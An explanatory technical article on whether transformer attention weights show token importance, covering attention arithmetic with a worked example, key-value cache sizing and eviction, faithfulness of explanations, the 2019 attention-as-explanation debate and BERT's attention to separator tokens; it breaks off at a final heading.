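# Do attention weights show which tokens matter in a transformer?

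## Attention weights, the key-value cache and three meanings of importance

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use it or a close variant. Its central operation, attention, mixes information between positions in the text. For each position, attention computes numbers between 0 and 1, called attention weights, that determine how much that position draws on each of the others.

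Attention weights are easy to extract, and for any one position they add up to 1, so they look like a ready-made explanation. Researchers often draw them as a heat-map over the text and read the darkest words as the ones that mattered. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that, as a side benefit, "self-attention could yield more interpretable models", and many of the patterns they inspected seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence. Whether it is right to read the weights this way depends a good deal on what "mattered" means. A token can matter to a single attention computation, to the model's final answer, or to text that the model has not generated yet, and an attention weight relates differently to each.

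### One attention head

A transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, at each position. An attention head multiplies that vector by three matrices learned in training and so obtains three shorter vectors. The query determines what the position will draw on. The key is the vector against which the head matches queries from other positions. The value is the content that the head passes on. Writing $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$:

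$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

To compute its output at position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ at each position $j$ (it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results) and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key. This gives the attention score $s_{ij}$. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

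$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_n e^{s_{in}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Many papers call the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ an "attention score", but scores and weights are different quantities. A score can be any number, and the weights depend only on the differences between scores, so a position whose score is higher than another's by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight. The weights always sum to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to the query. In that case, language models put much of the weight on the first token, a position that researchers call an attention sink.

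Suppose the text is "The soup burned" and the head is computing its output at "burned", where the query is (2, 0, 1, 1). Each key has four numbers, so the head divides each dot product by 2. Each value has only two numbers, to keep the example small.

| Token | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.67 | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.13, 0.07) |
| soup | (1, 2, 1, 1) | 2 | 0.24 | (2, 1) | (0.49, 0.24) |
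| burned | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.09 | (1, 3) | (0.09, 0.27) |

The output is the sum of the last column, (0.71, 0.58). "The" receives two thirds of the weight but contributes the smallest of the three vectors in that sum, because its value vector is so short.

A model that generates text from left to right also needs causal masking. During training it processes a whole passage at once and predicts the next token at every position, so a head that could draw on later positions would simply copy the answer. Causal masking prevents this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. The query at "soup" can then draw only on "The" and "soup", and the query at "The" only on "The". Models such as BERT, which label or classify a finished text, don't use this mask. Causal masking also biases rankings based on the total attention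 each token receives towards earlier tokens, because every query can give weight to the first token but only the final query can give weight to the last.

### From one head to a whole model

Each layer of a transformer runs several heads side by side. The original model had eight per layer, each with its own matrices and therefore its own weights. Vaswani and colleagues described the layer as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by an output matrix $W_O$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that one can cut $W_O$ into a block for each head, multiply each head's output by its own block, and add up the results, with exactly the same outcome. The layer's output at position $i$ then becomes a double sum, over heads $h$ and over positions $j$, which Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*,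 write as

$$o_i = \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} \, \tilde v_j^{(h)}, \qquad \tilde v_j^{(h)} = v_j^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

The projected value vector $\tilde v_j^{(h)}$ is what the head would add to the model's running state if position $j$ had a weight of 1. The attention weight only scales this vector. The query and key matrices set the weight, while the value and output matrices set the vector's length and direction. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the choice of which tokens to move information from is completely separable from what information to move. The weight and the vector both depend on $x_j$, so training may well make the weight correlate with the vector's length, positively or negatively, but the formula doesn't require a large weight to go with a long vector.

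The double sum also shows a problem with averaging weights over heads, a common way to get a single heat-map. Each head's weights sum to 1 whether the head adds a long vector to the layer's output or almost nothing, so a plain average counts all heads equally. Llama-3-70B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers with 64 query heads each, so averaging over all its heads combines 5,120 attention weights for every pair of positions.

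The layer adds $o_i$ to the vector already at position $i$. A feed-forward network, a small network that works on each position separately, then adds its own output. Each later layer repeats these two steps. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) can write each score as a sum with one term for each head in each layer, one for each feed-forward network, and one for the original embedding. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors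 along the way, and the decomposition treats the scaling factor as a constant. The terms capture only direct contributions, so they leave out indirect effects such as a head in layer 3 changing the input to the heads in later layers.

What an attention weight refers to depends on the layer. In the first layer, the vector at position $j$ reflects the token there and its place in the text, so a weight on the position is a weight on the token. From the second layer on, the vector at $j$ also contains information that earlier heads brought in from other positions. A head that gives a large weight to "burned" may therefore be using information about "soup". Conversely, the last position may give "soup" no weight in the top layer even though its prediction depends on "soup", because that information reached it through "burned" in lower layers. Attention weights also don't show how the residual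 stream carries each position's own content upward or how the feed-forward networks transform it.

### The key-value cache

A language model generates text one token at a time, and at each step the new position's query needs the keys and values of all the positions before it. Causal masking prevents earlier positions from depending on later ones, so their keys and values stay the same as the text gets longer. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in the key-value cache. According to Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems*, the cache makes the work at each step grow in proportion to the text length rather than to its square. The cache does not contain attention weights or past queries, which the model no longer needs. FlashAttention, the standard software for computing attention on graphics processors, processes the text in small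 pieces and never writes the full set of weights to main memory, so anyone who wants to inspect them has to arrange for that separately.

For each token, the cache contains one key and one value for every layer and every key-value head. (In many recent models several query heads share a single key-value head, to save memory.) Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size in bytes as

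$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

where the 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes each. That comes to 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes for a single token, and about 42 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens. The model's own parameters take 140 GB, but they take the same 140 GB however long the text is and however many users the model is serving, while every separate text needs its own cache.

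Newer designs use less memory per token, but the cache still grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Kozyrev and Maiboroda (2026), in *Minima-KV*, make the same calculation for Qwen3.6-27B, in which only 16 of the 64 layers keep a growing cache and the rest keep a state of fixed size. They get 65,536 bytes per token, a fifth of the figure for Llama-3-70B, but the cache still reaches 8 GiB at 128K tokens. Small machines run out of memory sooner. Mao and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B, with its parameters compressed to 4 bits each, exhausts a 24 GB graphics card after roughly 24,000 generated tokens, while reasoning models routinely write 32,000 on hard problems.

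One remedy is eviction, which permanently deletes some cache entries. Many eviction rules use past attention weights to decide which entries to keep. Each entry belongs to one head in one layer, so deleting it is much less drastic than removing a word from the prompt. That head can no longer attend to the token, but the other heads still can, and later positions may already contain information from it.

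### Contribution, effect on the answer and future use

The narrowest sense of importance is contribution to a head's output: how much of what the head writes comes from a given position. Measuring it requires no experiment, since the output is a sum and one can inspect its terms. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed taking the length of each term, that is, of the weight multiplied by the projected value vector. A large weight on a very short vector then counts for little, as it should. Length alone has a blind spot, however, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out and both still score highly. Cunningham and Cirone therefore measure how far each term points along the head's total output $o_i$:

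$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \times \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

These contributions also sum to 1, and a contribution is negative when the position's projected value vector points against the result. In the soup example, if the output matrix leaves the values as they are, the contributions of "The", "soup" and "burned" are 0.16, 0.58 and 0.26, against weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each contribution depends on the weight and on the length and direction of the projected value vector. The weights therefore rank the positions correctly if these vectors have similar lengths and directions, and how similar they are in trained models has to be measured.

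Most people who look at a heat-map have a broader meaning in mind, the effect on the answer, which is how much the prediction changes when an input token is removed or changed. Measuring this takes an experiment. In the simplest version, described by Ferrando and colleagues, one removes the token, runs the whole model again and takes the difference in the probability of the predicted word. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), lists deleting, masking and replacing tokens as the variants in use. The result depends on every head, every layer and the feed-forward networks, so one head's weights may be a poor guide to it even when they describe that head's output well. Testing one token at a time can also miss words that matter. If a film review calls the film "dull" twice, deleting either word may leave the prediction unchanged,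 and the test would then rate both as unimportant.

Future use of a cache entry is how much later generation would suffer if the model lost a stored key and value. The direct measurement is to delete the entry, let the model carry on and compare the results with those from a full cache. For one head and one query there is also a formula, which Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, derive from the fact that the remaining weights must again sum to 1. If entry $i$ has weight $a_i$ and value $v_i$, and the head's output before deletion is $o$ (here the output before it passes through the output matrix), then deletion changes the output by an amount equal to the length of

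$$\frac{a_i}{1 - a_i}\,(v_i - o)$$

In the soup example, the formula shows that deleting "The", the token that contributes least, shifts the output most. The shift is 1.40, from (0.71, 0.58) to (1.73, 1.54), compared with 0.44 for deleting "soup" and 0.24 for deleting "burned". The output more than doubles in length because the two thirds of the weight that was on "The", which has a short value vector, moves to two tokens with long ones. Setting the value vector of "The" to zero and leaving all the weights unchanged shifts the output by only 0.15. "Removing a token from the head" can therefore mean two operations with very different results. In this example, the attention weights rank the three tokens correctly by the effect of deletion but incorrectly by contribution.

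Attention weights may also fail to show which entries can be deleted safely. The formula contains the difference $v_i - o$, so deleting an entry whose value equals the head's current output causes no loss, even if its weight is 0.67. Bilal and colleagues conclude that attention alone is insufficient, because an entry is important to the output only if its weight is non-negligible and its value differs from what the head would produce without it.

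The larger obstacle is that future use depends on queries that do not yet exist when the model has to choose what to delete. Past weights predict future use only to the extent that later queries resemble earlier ones. A telephone number in the middle of a long document may receive almost no weight until someone asks for it, so a method that relied on weights recorded while the model was processing the document would treat the number as safe to discard. Bilal and colleagues try to get around this by having the model write a few short trial continuations, using the resulting queries to measure how much harm each deletion would do, and then discarding the continuations.

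### Faithful and plausible explanations

An attention heat-map that highlights "dull" in a negative film review would look right even if the model had relied on the director's name. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper describes an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

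Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human opinion cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. The explanation's usefulness cannot settle it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because highlighted content words would indicate a correct answer, but the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

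One can test a heat-map by erasing words from the input. If the highlighted words drove the decision, erasing them should change it, and erasing the others should not. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this into a formal definition with two conditions. The importance scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens under a stated family of interventions, such as replacing a token with a mask. The model's training must also have covered inputs altered in that way. The second condition addresses a weakness of erasure tests, which is that a model never trained on sentences with gaps may react to the gap rather than to the loss of the word.

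Faithfulness under this definition depends on the intervention. The same attention weights could predict quite well how removing a cache entry affects one head but predict badly how removing a word from the prompt affects the answer, so a claim that attention is or is not faithful should specify the intervention. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers kept refuting explanation methods with single counterexamples, which can eventually be found for any method that simplifies the model. They wanted to know where a method is faithful enough to use, and they allowed that the same method might be adequate for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions.

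## Changing the attention weights of single-layer text classifiers

The dispute over attention heat-maps began in 2019, and it was mostly about models simpler than a transformer: recurrent text classifiers with a single attention layer. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running vector as it goes. The usual kind, the bidirectional LSTM, does this once from each end of the text and joins the results, which gives every word a vector $h_t$, its hidden state. One attention head computes a weight for each hidden state and adds the hidden states up in those proportions. A final layer then turns the sum into a prediction. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a film review is positive:

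$$o = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat y = \sigma(\theta \cdot o)$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned vector, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Attention weights are most likely to rank words by importance in a single-layer classifier, because each word has exactly one weight, with no heads or layers to average over, and only one step separates the weighted sum from the answer. Even here, a word's contribution depends on its hidden state as well as its weight. Since $\theta \cdot o = \sum_t \alpha_t (\theta \cdot h_t)$, each word adds its weight times $\theta \cdot h_t$, the extent to which its hidden state favours a positive answer. If a text has three words and these numbers are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, every possible set of weights gives a prediction between 0.87 and 0.89.

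### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained classifiers of this kind on seven yes-or-no tasks, including judging film reviews, sorting news articles and recognising diabetes from hospital discharge notes. They also included question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should rank the words much as other measures of importance do, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

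They compared the weights with two other measures, the gradient and the leave-one-out effect. The gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly. They held the attention weights fixed when computing it, so it leaves out a word's influence on the weights. The leave-one-out effect, the simplest version of the effect on the answer, is the change in the prediction when the word is removed. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

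For recurrent models, the average τ between weights and gradients ranged from −0.02, on a toy question-answering task, to 0.49, on tweets about drug side effects. For IMDB film reviews it was about 0.44. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings put 72% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The weights' agreement with leave-one-out effects was no better, with average τ ranging from −0.01 to 0.47.

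Jain and Wallace also trained models that encoded each word separately, with no information from its neighbours. The average correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. On the task of sorting baseball posts from hockey posts, it rose from 0.07 to 0.79 for one of the two classes. So the weight on the hidden state at "waste" is a fair guide to how much that word matters if the hidden state contains only that word, but a much poorer guide once a recurrent network has mixed in the rest of the review.

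Next, they kept the trained model and the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. They then searched, separately for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. The search often found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. In one negative review, the model had put much of its weight on "waste", in "what a waste of time", and predicted 0.01. It also predicted 0.01 when the weights were concentrated on "was".

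Diabetes was an exception, because changing the weights did change the prediction when the model classified a patient as diabetic. Jain and Wallace guessed that a few words in these patients' notes are nearly conclusive, so shifting attention away from them removes the evidence for the prediction.

Elsewhere, the similarity of the hidden states explains part of the result. The more alike they are, the less the choice of weights affects their sum. If they were identical, the weights would rank their contributions to the head's output perfectly but show nothing about the answer, which would be the same under any weights. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) reports the hidden states' conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all, which would be 1 if they all pointed the same way. In LSTM models, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets.

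### Deleting hidden states in order of weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They asked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, leaving aside which words each hidden state reflects. They set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. For a single head, zeroing and rescaling the weights is the same operation as evicting a cache entry. Their models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the star ratings of film, product and business reviews. Some models attended directly to words, while others attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. For the latter, the tests changed only the weights on sentences.

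Deleting the item with the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than deleting a random item, and in the exceptions the two items' weights were usually close. This is the most favourable result for attention in this part of the dispute, but the effects were mostly small. In the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, 84% to 90% of test texts kept their predicted class after either deletion, although these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. On the Yahoo questions, deleting the top sentence changed the class when deleting a random one did not in 8.7% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.3%. Redundancy probably explains part of why the effects were small, since a question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences.

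Serrano and Smith then deleted items one after another until the predicted class changed. A good order should need few deletions. They compared a random order with three others, which ranked items by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, and by the product of gradient and weight. The attention order often beat the random one but did clearly worse than the gradient order. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer deletions than the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more. In ten of those models, it needed fewer on more than half of the test texts.

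The weights were more useful for finding a single decisive item than for finding a set. In 14 of the 24 models, deleting the item with the largest weight changed the class more often than deleting the item with the largest gradient. Deleting the item with the largest product of weight and gradient changed the class more often than deleting the item with the largest weight in all 24. This fits the arithmetic above, because the gradient with respect to a weight measures how far the hidden state favours the predicted class, which is the factor $\theta \cdot h_t$ that the weight leaves out. Multiplying the two approximates the item's whole contribution to the decision.

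How much the encoder mixed information between words mattered here too. In recurrent models that attended directly to words, changing the predicted class often required deleting a large share of the hidden states, sometimes nearly all of them. Far fewer deletions were enough when the encoder mixed in only a few neighbouring words, and fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, deleting in order of attention weight worked about as well as deleting in order of gradient, or better. These results agree with Jain and Wallace's comparison of encoders, which was done independently and used different tests.

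### Retraining the model instead of overwriting its weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so overwriting the weights by hand produces values that the model itself might never compute. They also argued that the search was too easy. For an average IMDB review of 179 words, it could adjust 179 weights while keeping only one output steady, and it could start afresh for every review. Finally, they argued that the first explanation may still be a good one even if a second exists.

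Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention at all by retraining them with equal weights on every word. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. Equal weights lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934 on two news tasks, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. They dropped both news tasks, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The news results make the shuffling experiments somewhat less convincing, because shuffling should hardly matter in a model that does almost as well with equal weights.

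They also trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary between ordinary training runs. The weights stayed much the same on single sentences from film reviews but varied a good deal on discharge notes of patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those notes were therefore less remarkable than they seemed.

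Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the text-by-text search with a second model, the adversary, trained to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. The adversary computes its weights with a working attention layer and must use the same parameters for every text. This was harder than overwriting weights by hand, but it was possible. On IMDB reviews, an adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 of 0.905 against the original's 0.902. On the diabetes dataset, F1 stayed at 0.775 up to a divergence of about 0.41 but fell to 0.690 at 0.65. Models they trained only to match the predictions had divergences between 0.04 and 0.10.

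The last test used a simple network that processes each word on its own, with fixed weights supplied from elsewhere. If a set of weights picks out informative words, the network should perform well with it. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Task | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Original LSTM's weights | Adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
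| Anaemia (acute or chronic) | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights scored best or within 0.001 of the best on every task, so they are not arbitrary. It is less clear whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging explanations by their usefulness applies here because the LSTM processed the whole text before it computed the weights, so the weights may have helped the simple network by passing on information about context.

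On IMDB, the simple network classified reviews less accurately with the adversary's weights than with equal weights, yet the adversary itself did as well as the original model. The adversary was therefore accurate even though its heat-map highlighted words of little use on their own. Its recurrent encoder probably carried the useful information to those positions, where the attention layer collected it. Wiegreffe and Pinter offered the test in defence of attention, but it also shows how a trained model can have a misleading heat-map.

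Jain and Wiegreffe later reviewed the dispute in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). They agreed that both searches had found alternative weights, with varying success, and that attention in LSTM models can be faithful under certain conditions, depending on the dataset and the model. The unqualified claim in Jain and Wallace's title therefore does not hold. The weak correlation with gradients and leave-one-out effects still holds, at least for recurrent encoders, and so does the claim that the weights do not single out one reason for a prediction. Jain accepted that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which of them the model used, a question that none of the four tests settles.

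*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, describes a later experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers on gender-biased data while penalising attention to words such as pronouns. The models still used the pronouns, but the heat-maps no longer showed it. Anyone who relied on the heat-maps to check for bias would have wrongly concluded that the models were unbiased.

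### Input saliency as an alternative

For Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, the debate had neglected the purpose of the explanation. In most of the papers the goal, stated or not, was to find the input words most relevant to a prediction. The implied user was a developer, to whom faithfulness matters more than plausibility. Researchers had already designed a family of techniques for exactly this, called input saliency methods. One of the simplest, gradient × input, scores word $i$ as

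$$\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \cdot x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the word's embedding and $f_c$ is the model's output for class $c$. The result estimates how much the output would fall if one replaced the embedding with zeros. The estimate can fail when the model is already very confident, because the gradient is then close to zero even for decisive words. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank text and the real one. Occlusion, a form of the leave-one-out test, blanks out each word in turn, which takes $n+1$ runs of the model for a text of $n$ words.

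Saliency methods typically account for the whole computation from the input words to the prediction. An attention weight describes only one point in that computation, where a word's representation may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judged attention by how well it matched gradients when they could have used the gradients themselves. Attention is not much more convenient either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

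Bibal and colleagues give two reasons for continuing to work on attention. Models already learn attention weights to perform well, so it would be useful if those weights could also explain the output without a separate tool. The debate had also led to new training methods that make the weights more faithful. These are reasons to improve attention, but they do not make an ordinary model's weights a better guide to which inputs are relevant.

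Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that saliency methods have weaknesses too. In occlusion, as in all erasure tests, the model may be reacting to the gap left by the missing word. Some saliency methods had also given unreliable results in earlier tests. And a list of scores, one per word, is a very limited explanation, because it cannot show, for example, that two words matter only in combination. Bastings and Filippova did not recommend a particular method, and they accepted that attention might suit other goals. In one study they cite, attention that researchers had trained on human judgements helped people finish a task faster.

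### When the saliency methods disagree

In Jain and Wallace's recurrent models, gradients and leave-one-out effects agreed better with each other than either did with attention, though Jain and Wallace never claimed that gradients were the truth. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) checked whether such agreement holds for newer methods and for a transformer. They compared five saliency methods, including integrated gradients and LIME, which masks words at random and fits a simple model to the results. They tested an LSTM classifier like Jain and Wallace's and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. DistilBERT has many sets of attention weights, so they combined these weights with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much information from each input token reaches a later position. The table shows the average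 Kendall's τ over five tasks, leaving out pairs of saliency methods that share most of their algorithm.

| Rankings compared | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency methods with each other | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with saliency methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On the transformer, attention agreed with the saliency methods slightly more than those methods agreed with one another. If low agreement disqualified attention there, it would also disqualify every saliency method. For example, LIME and another saliency method, DeepLIFT, had an average τ of 0.003 when the task was to spot duplicate questions, which means almost no correlation.

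The LSTM results support Jain and Wallace, but only for tasks with a single text. On film-review sentences, the saliency methods agreed with each other at τ values of 0.44 or more, while attention agreed with them at only 0.11 to 0.14. When the model had to compare two sentences, the saliency methods agreed with each other much less. On one such dataset, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed at only 0.25, and attention agreed with the saliency methods at 0.22 to 0.32.

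Kendall's τ can also exaggerate disagreement, because it gives the order of two trivial words as much influence as the order of the two most important ones. A follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), gives an example from the transformer in which nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically", yet the average τ is 0.01. More fundamentally, comparing rankings makes sense only if there is one correct ranking. If two words together create a contradiction, it isn't clear which should rank first. Without a known correct answer, a high correlation shows only that two rankings are similar, and Neely and colleagues urged researchers to stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention.

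The 2021 paper recommends diagnostic tests of each method instead. The 2022 paper also suggests trying several methods and checking which explanations fit human intuition for the case at hand, but this tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Serrano and Smith's deletion tests require neither agreement between methods nor human judgement, because they compare the weights with changes in the model's output. Their results still apply only to the kind of deletion they perform.

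### From one attention layer to many

The finding that attention weights hardly matter to the prediction should not be carried over to transformers. Neely and colleagues also trained both of their models, an LSTM and DistilBERT, with equal attention weights. The LSTM lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on every task. DistilBERT lost 18 points, from 77.9% to 59.9%, on one task of deciding whether a sentence follows from another, and 10 points on a second. On film reviews it lost only one or two. Transformers thus depend heavily on their weights for some tasks, mainly those that involve comparing texts. The LSTM may have lost little even on those tasks because it computed its weights for each sentence separately.

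However, a model can need its attention weights even if they don't rank words by importance. In the recurrent models, the weights became a poor guide to which words mattered once the encoder had mixed information from different words. A transformer mixes information across positions again in every layer, which is a good reason to expect the same problem, but the 2019 experiments did not measure it in transformers. Serrano and Smith warned that models with several heads, or with attention layers that produce many outputs at once, might behave differently. Three years later, Bibal and colleagues still found only a few studies of attention as explanation in models with several heads.

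A transformer also produces many sets of attention weights, so there is no single heat-map to test. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a language model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer produces about 160,000 sets for a text of 100 tokens. To get one number per word, researchers have to pick a layer, average over heads or combine the weights in some other way, and a poor result may be due to that choice.

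*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases in which a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases in which it failed. At the point of decision, the average attention weight on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.012 when the model complied and 0.011 when it failed. The average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages don't explain the failures, but they don't rule out an explanation involving attention either. A few heads may have attended differently without changing the average much. Or the heads may have attended to the same positions but added different vectors to the residual stream, which a heat map of the weights cannot show.

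## BERT's attention to the separator token

Many attention heads in BERT put most of their weight on the separator token, which has no content and adds almost nothing to their output. BERT is an early transformer that Google trained mainly to fill in missing words. Its input can contain two passages, with a classification token before the first and a separator token after each.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined the 144 heads of BERT's base version (12 layers of 12 heads) on 1,000 stretches of Wikipedia, each with two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separators. Evenly spread attention would have given the two separators about 1/64 of the total. Heads in early layers attended heavily to the classification token, and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas. Clark and colleagues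 suggest that these tokens stand out because the separator and classification tokens appear in every input and are never hidden during training, while full stops and commas are the most common tokens apart from "the".

### Evidence that the separator does little

Clark and colleagues found that the heads computing the separator's own vector put more than 90% of their weight on the separators themselves. This is evidence against the idea that the separator collects a summary of its passage for other heads to use, because building that summary should require attention to the whole passage.

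Heads with a recognisable function gave a better clue. In one head in layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs. The object's largest weight falls on the right verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40% for the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. Words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator in this head. Clark and colleagues therefore proposed that heads attend to the separator when their function does not apply, and that this attention is a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

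To test this, they computed how fast BERT's error in predicting missing words changes with each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, this gradient is very small for the separator. The result has a simple connection to the value vectors. If $L$ is the error and $o_i$ is the attention layer's output at position $i$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot \tilde v_j$$

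so the gradient is small whenever the projected value vector $\tilde v_j$ is short. It can also be small because the vector points in a direction that doesn't affect the error.

The gradient treats each weight as if it could change alone, but in a real head, less weight on the separator means more weight on other tokens, which may change the output a great deal. If the no-op account is right, a large weight on the separator is important because it keeps the other weights small. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that many studies leave out the special tokens and analyse only attention between words, and warns that their conclusions may not hold if attention to the special tokens matters when the model runs. For example, a head that gives 0.98 to the separators and 0.02 to a verb adds very little from the verb, but dropping the separators and rescaling makes the verb appear to receive all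 the attention.

### Short value vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the vectors directly on 992 Wikipedia passages of the same kind. For separators, the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its projected value vector was −0.69, so separators with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token and −0.25 for full stops and commas. When they multiplied weight by length, the contributions of all these tokens were generally small.

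For all other tokens, the correlation was only −0.06, so the lengths neither cancel nor reinforce the weights. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean, and a vector 22% longer than another offsets an attention score only 0.2 lower. Differences in length will therefore mostly reorder ordinary words with similar weights. Lengths vary much more in some heads, and in the most variable one they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

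Common words generally have shorter value vectors. Averaged over all heads, the correlation between a word's frequency rank (higher for rarer words) and the length of its value vector was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was 0.06. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mainly through their value vectors.

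Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure on a German-to-English translation model, using sentences in which people had marked the corresponding words. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest attention weight, and then the one with the largest product of weight and vector length. In the best layer, the second method lowered the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%. One reason was that the end-of-sentence token, like BERT's separator, received large weights but had a short vector. Agreement with human judgement makes the rankings more plausible, but doesn't necessarily make them more faithful to how the model works.

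The product of attention weight and vector length also measures a token's contribution only up to the head's output. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) describes a later method, Value Zeroing, as more reliable because it accounts for the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network.

### Why a head needs a token to ignore

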